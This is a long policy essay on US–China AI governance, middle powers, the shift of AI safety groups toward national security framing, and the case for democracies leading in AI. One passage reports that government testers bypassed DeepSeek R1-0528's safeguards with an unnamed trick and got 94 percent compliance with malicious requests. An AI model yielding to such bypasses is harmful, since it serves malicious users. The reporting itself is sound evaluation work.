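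Li's proposal emphasized coordinating rules and standards and helping poorer countries use AI, so the organization belongs mainly to the first two levels. The offer appeals to these countries, especially because they can run Chinese open-weight models themselves. But few of China's new partners train frontier models, so even a strict rule among them would mostly restrain China. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States sought AI talks in September because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. That explanation flatters China, and domestic pressure may have mattered as much, since prominent Americans in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation for weeks.

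In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, both for exchanging information. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

Governments have come closest to negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to do so. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus,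 so any member can block a result.

The Geneva mandate is more concrete than the principle Bessent announced a day earlier, because it has a timetable and a body to do the work. It could lead to binding limits on how armies use AI, as the Asilomar signatories had hoped. But it would not limit how powerful a model anyone trains, so even a fully successful treaty could leave the race to superintelligence unaffected.

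A Cambridge study of 1,041 policy documents disputes the view that AI governance is simply fragmenting into rival blocs. Events in 2026 offer some support for the study. American and Chinese officials now both speak of keeping AI under human control, and both want to hear about serious incidents. But policy documents are better evidence of what governments consider important than of what they would give up. Two countries can write very similar principles and still refuse to let each other test a model. The United States and China are probably closer on principles than they were in 2025, but they have not begun common testing, and they are moving further apart on chips.

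### Can middle powers influence frontier AI?

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, which are rich or influential but far behind the United States and China in frontier AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them in January 2026 to act together, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". They are not part of the US-China dialogue, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether they could still influence frontier development.

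The main reason to think middle powers could influence the superpowers is that American companies depend on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on optics from Germany. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Amadori and colleagues, proposes that such countries form a coalition against superintelligence and use trade to pressure the superpowers to join.

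So far the United States has made more use of this dependence than the middle powers. Under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Using the same machines as leverage against the United States would be much harder, because ASML makes an essential part, the light source, in California, and many middle powers rely on the United States for defence. A coalition would also have to stay united while the United States offered each member better access to chips and models in return for leaving.

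The European Union already uses access to its market as another source of influence. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks if they offer those models in Europe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. The Act binds American companies without the US government's agreement, so middle powers can influence how developers behave. But a company can delay or skip a European release and still train the model in the United States. The European market is also worth less to a company that keeps its strongest models for its own research or for a few approved customers.

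Sceptics point out that a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and that a country that trains no frontier models has no frontier development to slow down. Small groups also reach agreement more easily, which favours leaving the hardest bargaining to the United States and China. On this view, middle powers should prepare for the effects of AI and buy reliable access to it instead of trying to control its development.

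Middle powers have probably had the most influence where they offered something both superpowers lacked. Britain brought the United States and China together at Bletchley, where both could sign a British declaration without making a concession to the other. Its testing institute also became skilled enough that American companies let it examine models before release. An institute in a third country might be able to test American and Chinese models by the same methods more easily than either superpower could test the other's. It would still need permission from both governments, and American developers currently give Britain access voluntarily.

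## When and why AI safety organizations adopted a national security framing

In 2018, many people in the AI safety field saw talk of a race between countries as a danger in itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted "increasing rhetoric around an AI 'arms race'" and concluded that organizations working on AI policy would have to work hard to moderate it. By February 2025, OpenAI and Google had said that democracies should lead in AI development, Anthropic was supplying American intelligence agencies, and the British government had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

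### Securitization

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Someone with authority names a threat and something that needs protection. The attempt succeeds only if an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates the exceptional response. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a security matter, whether or not the threat is real. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) cites three examples of successful securitization: US export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment in AI, and visa limits for Chinese AI researchers. It also predicts that AGI is easier to securitize than everyday AI products, because nobody has experience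 of AGI that might contradict the warnings.

The AI safety field had warned of an existential threat from the beginning, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) counts such warnings as attempts at securitization. But the field wanted to protect humanity, whereas a national security framing is usually about protecting one country or a group of allies. That difference affects which exceptional measures seem justified. Someone who fears for humanity might want every country to stop developing superintelligence, while someone who fears for the United States might reject the same proposal because it would give up an American advantage.

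### Four meanings of the term

People use "national security framing" for four different things, and an organization can adopt one without the others.

| Meaning | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks as the risk | Worrying mainly about AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015 but opposes a race for national advantage |
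| Security language | Describing AI risks in terms that officials already care about | ControlAI, a British campaign group, warns lawmakers that superintelligence would compromise national security, and asks them to regulate it |
| A national lead as the goal | Wanting one's own country or its allies to stay ahead | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in 2024 without working for the military |
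| Defence work | Supplying armed forces or intelligence agencies | Google began helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage in 2017, years before it argued publicly that democracies should lead |

Critics of the framing usually object to pursuing a national lead or to defence work. Its defenders often respond by citing the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, which many of those critics agree is real.

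### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The field's first large investment in national security expertise was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, granted it $55 million over five years. Luke Muehlhauser, who had doubted in 2013 that the world's elites would handle AI well, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. He announced CSET's launch that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

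CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency and earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. The founding team also included a former CIA China analyst and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing.

Open Philanthropy funded CSET but did not want it to promote an American lead. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents and, if pursued single-mindedly, could make accidents and arms races much more likely. Open Philanthropy hoped officials would take this warning seriously if it came from people with security credentials. It also worried that a think tank on AI and security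 might draw attention to the subject too early and provoke harmful regulation.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which CSET said brought its total funding above $100 million. By then some of CSET's people were moving into government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a WIRED report, traces key work on the October 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who later became Anthropic's head of national security policy.

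The export controls aimed to slow China's progress in AI and were America's main policy for preserving its superiority. Open Philanthropy had backed people who helped create the controls, partly so that they would warn officials against chasing superiority. These people may have thought that a longer lead would leave more time for safety. Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

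### OpenAI

Sam Altman had used the argument about China privately since OpenAI's early years. The New Yorker reported, as Transformer recounts, that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2018, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first.

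Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version kept a rule that customers must not "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesman, Niko Felix, said OpenAI wanted clearer rules and the freedom to discuss "national security use cases that align with our mission". OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. A spokesperson told Army Technology it had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed this work.

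Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineer at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI's new policy emphasized legality over safety. Armies can legally do many things that would be dangerous with a model that generates false information. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not help with weapons development, narrowly defined. If OpenAI had only wanted to permit defensive cybersecurity, it could have made an exception and kept the general ban on military use.

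Altman made the case for an American lead in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. GZERO Media (2024) summarized the article as describing a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. Altman asked for more infrastructure and better cybersecurity, and also for new models of global governance. On October 24, the day the White House published a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". OpenAI now lists three guiding principles for its programme of partnerships with foreign governments, the first of which is "Extend and maintain our technology leadership".

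OpenAI's defence work also moved closer to combat. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, an American weapons company, improve its defences against drones. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* to accompany a longer set of principles. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. But the principles do not rule out offensive military operations, and they allow some work on choosing targets if it passes a stricter review. A commander can exercise human judgment by setting limits in advance on where, for how long and against what kind of target a system may operate, without a person approving every action.

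### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He expected China's rulers to realize how important AGI was and warned, as quoted in Transformer, that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to protect its AI labs against espionage and to spend a trillion dollars on computing infrastructure and power. He also expected the government to take over the development of superintelligence.

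Aschenbrenner accepted much of the field's case that AI could escape human control, but he thought a clear American lead would make this danger easier to deal with. The 2018 literature review had recommended calming an arms race, whereas he argued that the United States had to win it before the country could take the time to be careful. His essays reached readers in Washington and on Wall Street who had never followed the field's debates.

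Aschenbrenner then founded an investment fund named after the essays. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He now profits if companies build what he recommended, which is a reason to check his later forecasts carefully. The fund does not show why he wrote the essays, since he founded it afterwards.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was combining several kinds of security argument by July 2023. He warned a US Senate subcommittee that month that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack, and he advised the United States to secure its supply of AI chips so that it could keep its lead. He may have held similar views before Anthropic existed. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?*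 that, as he understands it, Amodei led the scaling up of GPT-3 at OpenAI partly to increase the company's lead over China. Ngo does not quote Amodei on this.

Anthropic's work for the security services began with contractual exceptions to its usage policy, which *Expanding access to Claude for government* described in June 2024. The exceptions allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. That October, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips.

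On November 7, 2024, two days after the American presidential election, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data company that works mainly for governments and armed forces. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) said the partnership was meant to help intelligence and defence agencies process large amounts of data quickly. Claude would run on a system accredited at Impact Level 6, which allows it to handle information classified as secret, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

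The work expanded over the next two years:

- **June 2025.** Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the company as saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already used them.
- **Summer 2025.** In a post about its work for the Defense Department, Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas that Claude would support at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.
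- **October 2025.** Anthropic planned to let defence customers use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a person involved, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Until then they had used it for tasks such as analysing cyber threats.
- **June 2026.** Reports emerged that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, as Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, recounts.

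Anthropic supported democracies leading in AI, but it did not agree to everything the Pentagon asked. It kept some restrictions on military use, which led to disputes with the American government.

### Google

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise from its AI principles on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and a more complex geopolitical landscape. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", almost the same words OpenAI had used three months earlier.

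This was a marked change for Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles and, in 2018, a pledge never to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Google changed less than the announcement suggests, because it had kept selling cloud computing to the Pentagon while the promise was in force.

### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". ORF Middle East interprets the change as a move from safety, which deals with unintended harm from within an AI system, to security, which deals with outsiders who attack or misuse one.

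That distinction does not describe the institute's work very well. It had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start, and it continued to study loss of control under its new name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The British government changed how it presented the institute more than what the institute studied, although a new team began work on criminal uses of AI.

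The US AI Safety Institute changed more than Britain's, which replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left after Donald Trump returned to office and replaced Joe Biden's AI policy. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was suspicious of both safety and security as grounds for regulation, and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre still had to examine cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it was also supposed to assess foreign AI systems and protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

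### Organizations that did not seek a national lead

In March 2023, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a worldwide end to large AI training runs in Time magazine. "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests," he wrote. MIRI has since put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods.

MIRI does make some security arguments. In the same article, Yudkowsky said countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Because this is such an exceptional measure, he was securitizing AI, in the Copenhagen School's sense, more strongly than Altman or Amodei. But he wanted to protect humanity as a whole, and the measure would apply equally to American and Chinese data centres.

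The Future of Life Institute also kept to an international approach. Its president, Max Tegmark, publicly rejected Amodei's proposed entente because he thought nobody could control the AI that the democracies would be racing to build. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

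ControlAI's work is some evidence that campaigners can gain access to politicians without promising a national lead in AI. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. Of these, 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation, although others had advised the group to focus on current issues. This is weaker evidence about the United States, where the AI companies are based and lobbying is heavier. Parliament had also not passed the regulation the lawmakers endorsed.

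### Comparing the explanations with the dates

The shift to a national security framing began before January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model convinced many Americans that China was close behind. CSET opened in 2019, Amodei advised senators to protect America's lead in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to the security services in 2024. R1 could have influenced Google's decision two weeks after its release, but Trump took office on the day R1 was released, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two led to the decision.

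China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 came early enough to influence all of these decisions, but it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute for one project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

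Chinese companies can build excellent models without their government trying to reach superintelligence first, so their progress since 2025 does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh. An American official might still reasonably worry about such models, especially if they help hackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

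Advances in dangerous capabilities are a better explanation for the later decisions than for the earlier ones. A person familiar with Anthropic's thinking told Axios in 2025 that better capabilities and reliability had made it possible to expand national security uses safely. The following spring, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that any intelligence agency would have wanted it. By contrast, The Intercept acknowledged that nothing OpenAI sold in January 2024 could plausibly be used to kill someone directly. OpenAI may have been preparing for stronger models, but it did not give that as its reason at the time.

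Some organizations wanted political access, and CSET's funder said so openly. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This motive also fits the British institute, which changed its name days after the new American administration made its dislike of "safety" clear. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI dropped its ban only two months after the Bletchley summit, when officials in Washington and London were eager to hear about safety.

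Commercial interest is a likely motive for the companies. Within days of OpenAI's policy change, Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could open a lucrative defence market. But that market was still small. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than twice as much as three years earlier but only about a seventh of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

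Favourable policies were probably worth more to the companies than military contracts. According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2025 advice on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used rivalry with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies with different interests drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, while the chip maker Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world.

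Money had little to do with why nonprofits adopted the framing; their choice of staff and funders mattered more. Open Philanthropy hired and funded people who knew the intelligence agencies, and those people later took the field's concerns into government. At OpenAI, the policy change came first. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined its board five months later, in June 2024. His appointment may have strengthened OpenAI's new direction but did not start it.

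The dates suggest that the organizations adopted the framing for different reasons. CSET grew out of a funder's plan to reach officials. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic already believed the United States should lead in AI, and their companies then developed products that security agencies wanted to buy. The AI safety institutes depended on governments and changed their names when the politics changed.

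### Ngo's three waves

Ngo offers a broader explanation, based on the field's growing influence. He divides its history into three waves:

1. **Orientation, from about 2005 to 2013.** A few thinkers, mostly in Oxford and online, worked out the main ideas. They had to be willing to question what everyone else took for granted.
2. **Mobilization, from about 2013.** People tried to act on those ideas. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy began funding the field, and OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team took shape. The field looked for a few very large successes and accepted that many projects would fail.
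3. **Influence at scale, from about 2022.** ChatGPT, the open letters, the summits and the safety institutes made the field a force in world politics.

Ngo argues that focusing on having a large effect worked in the second wave but became dangerous in the third. If a start-up fails, its investors lose some money, so its founders can focus on the size of their effect. Someone who influences a superpower's policy can do enormous harm, so they need to be sure that their effect is good. Ngo compares this risk to what happened with the environmental movement, which in his view made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power. He thinks it unclear whether AI safety advocates would improve relations between the United States and China.

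Open Philanthropy called CSET an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts a high risk of failure for the chance of a very large success. The think tank became influential, but its former staff helped bring about export controls that deepened the rivalry with China. That was a success only if the controls reduced the danger from AI more than the added hostility increased it.

Ngo's later account is harsher. In *What just happened?* he argues that people in the field became too ready to accept any calculation that made working with powerful institutions seem useful, and that such calculations are easy to skew because one can always imagine that someone worse would otherwise have done the same thing. He includes himself, and recalls that fear of alienating OpenAI led him to vote down an online post criticizing AI companies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its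 power* quotes his warning that the field is now sacrificing clear thinking about politics for conformity, just as it earlier conformed to the assumptions of mainstream AI research.

Ngo's argument explains why safety-minded people found it easy to join companies and governments. It helps less in judging a particular decision, since people can be right even when their conclusions suit them. One published reply to Ngo draws the opposite lesson from the same history, which is that the field has been naive about politics and should work more skilfully with people and institutions that have money and power, while a separate group of thinkers keeps it honest.

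### Leicht's account of the lost neutral experts

*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written by the policy researcher Anton Leicht after the Paris summit of February 2025, explains why the field's original way of influencing governments stopped working. Leicht argues that the field succeeded in 2023 because it reached politicians first. They knew they did not understand AI and were glad to hear from leading experts, who explained the technology and its dangers together. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met such experts repeatedly before he founded the safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

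In 2023 an advocate could talk about national security to a conservative and about the power of big technology companies to a liberal. Leicht gives two reasons why this could not last. Politicians now know more about AI, though less than they believe, so they no longer ask experts for a neutral introduction. The experts also have public records. An aide can find out in minutes which side someone took on SB 1047, and many Republicans see AI safety as regulation left over from the Biden years. By 2025 conservatives and liberals had already heard the arguments and knew who usually made them.

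Leicht argues that a new name does not solve this problem. If the head of "AI security" asks Congress for the same limits on open models as the former head of "AI safety" did, people will notice. The difference between safety and security then cannot simply be that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht says an organization must change some of its demands before it can change its image, and he asks which of its 2023 recommendations the field would give up. He notes that adding stricter export controls to the old list had not removed its political baggage.

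Leicht's account therefore explains the pressure to rename things in 2025 well, but it cannot explain CSET or OpenAI's policy change. Some of his more pessimistic judgements have held up less well. He thought advocates lacked enough public support to influence politicians, but by the autumn of 2026 prominent Americans in both technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation, and Trump had agreed to talks with China on AI's risks. Worrying evidence about the models probably contributed more to these developments than any renaming did.

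### The reply that the framing followed the evidence

Organizations that changed their approach can argue that they were responding to changes in the world. OpenAI says its national security policy evolved because of "changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". On this view, avoiding the military made sense when models could barely write a paragraph, but leaving democratic governments without expertise would be irresponsible once AI can break into their computers. Governments also cannot regulate a technology well if they have never used it.

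The record supports part of this defence. Many people thought Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons was speculative. In May 2025, within the two to three years he had predicted, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Mythos Preview then made AI-enabled hacking a practical problem for banks and governments. People who described AI as a security threat before these events were early, and it would be unfair to treat their warnings as marketing.

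But Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI has been held to unusually weak safety standards, whereas one might expect unusually strict ones if fear of what AI might do had been the main reason for working with the military. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which American engineers and regulators developed safety limits during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that a nuclear plant should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should calculate such risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

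No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI in weapons or critical infrastructure. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organizations of using their own judgement instead, and of citing the supposed race with China to justify adopting unreliable systems quickly. An adversary could exploit these systems' weaknesses, so haste might leave the United States less secure. The criticism is fair when applied to companies that sold models to the military before anyone had agreed on how reliable they had to be, but it doesn't apply to the whole field, since MIRI and the Future of Life Institute never asked for faster military adoption.

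The defence also cannot show that the evidence favours a national lead. A model that finds thousands of software flaws gives a government good reason to protect its networks, and perhaps to hire the people who built the model, but equally good reason to seek limits on such models everywhere. Anthropic drew both conclusions in June 2026, according to Goldstein. While its engineers were reportedly helping an American intelligence agency with offensive operations, the company published a report favouring a slowdown in AI development if leading laboratories in several countries could verify that the others had slowed too.

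## The argument that democracies must stay ahead in AI

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said that democracies should lead in AI. The case for this has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever has it.
2. Someone will build it soon.
3. Democracies will use it better than authoritarian governments would.
4. Democracies can keep their lead.
5. They will spend some of that lead on safety.

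Someone who mainly fears China's power needs only the first four, but someone who mainly fears loss of control also needs the fifth, because nobody benefits from being first to build a system that no one can control.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the best-known version of the argument, proposing an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would gain military superiority by building AI quickly and limiting its rivals' access to chips, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Three months later, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models, at least for a time. Those models could then help build better ones, which might make the lead last.

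Anthropic has since turned this argument into advice for lawmakers. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which gives democracies time to set the rules for AI. In the other, it does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing then uses AI for repression and hacking, and Chinese companies sell cheap systems around the world.

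Anthropic would profit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors. But it also gives up some revenue for its position by refusing customers with majority Chinese ownership.

### How much power a lead would give

Anthropic illustrates the danger with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws it exploited. Advanced AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so the country that leads in AI might also come to lead in other technologies.

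This shows that a lead would be valuable, but not that it would be decisive. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban, spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and still failed to keep them out of power. Countries fight most wars with only part of their strength, and political will often matters more than equipment. Superintelligence could be powerful enough to make this history irrelevant, but nobody has experience with it.

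Anthropic sometimes calls the competition a race, but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over who has the best models, who uses them most effectively at home, who sells them to the rest of the world and who stays politically stable as the economy changes. China could make up for having weaker models by doing well in some of the other areas. Chhabra told the senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large.

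A long contest is more plausible than a single moment of victory, but it undermines the hope that democracies can win first and be careful afterwards. If the contest has no end, the leader never reaches a point where it can safely slow down.

### Whether talk of a race causes one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can discourage cooperation and open discussion of risks, even if nobody is racing. An actual race would encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. Finally, winning the race could give somebody too much power.

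Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how American companies' warnings about China could start an AI arms race. The companies aim these warnings at officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing hear them too. If officials in Beijing come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subordinate, they have good reason to hurry. American officials will then see China hurrying and conclude that the warnings were right. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but thinks the companies are making that harder to prevent.

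China responded to American chip restrictions by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and by announcing a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry in May 2024. But the fund was its third of this kind in a decade, and Anthropic points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began years before the controls. Xi Jinping was already telling officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies. American policy may therefore have strengthened an ambition China already had.

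The objection is stronger for superintelligence, because there is little evidence that China's government is racing to build it, and American warnings could lead it to start.

The claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway also has a gap. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories at the frontier. If only these two countries can build superintelligence soon, an agreement between them could prevent it for some time. The claim is then a prediction that the two governments will fail to agree, and efforts to get ahead make that failure more likely.

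### Whether democracies would use AI better

Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will replace these enforcers, and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a huge scale.

American companies also take more precautions against misuse. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When American government testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison.

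These are good reasons to prefer American developers if people can control the AI systems those developers build. They matter much less otherwise, because a system that escapes control is just as dangerous whether or not its makers live in a democracy.

In practice, a lead for democracies also means a lead for the United States. American voters can punish a government that uses AI against them, but people in other countries cannot vote in American elections. States have often responded to a dominant power by arming themselves or forming alliances against it. Werner warns that if China expected the West to dominate it with AI, it might invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

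Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but the danger comes earlier, when a rival can see the gap growing and still has a chance to stop it.

### What the export controls cover

The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires companies to get a licence before exporting certain products. It can consider applications case by case or start from a presumption of refusal. The rules also apply to foreign factories that use American technology, including the Taiwanese ones that make Nvidia's chips.

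*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the first controls, in October 2022, applied to the whole of China. The Chinese government wants its military to have the best commercial AI, so the United States could not effectively cut off the military alone.

BIS has changed the rules many times since. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest change by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though with interruptions.

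| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send the most powerful AI chips and advanced chip-making tools to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A second round covers more chips and extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS adds 140 companies and other bodies to its trade blacklist | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule creates a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights | Tighter, but the Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce the rule |
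| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | New limits apply to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that in the first version of the controls, BIS underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips. That version also relied heavily on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were supposed to keep China from making anything that advanced. BIS issued a second round of controls the following month. Experts at the think tank CNAS (2023) predicted that the controls would "remain a moving target".

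Export controls work better if allies adopt them too, since Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking tools. The December 2024 round offered exemptions to countries that matched American rules, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Chhabra thought this had come too late to stop China from stockpiling equipment. He considered tools even more important than chips in the long run, because a country with a full set of tools can keep making chips for years.

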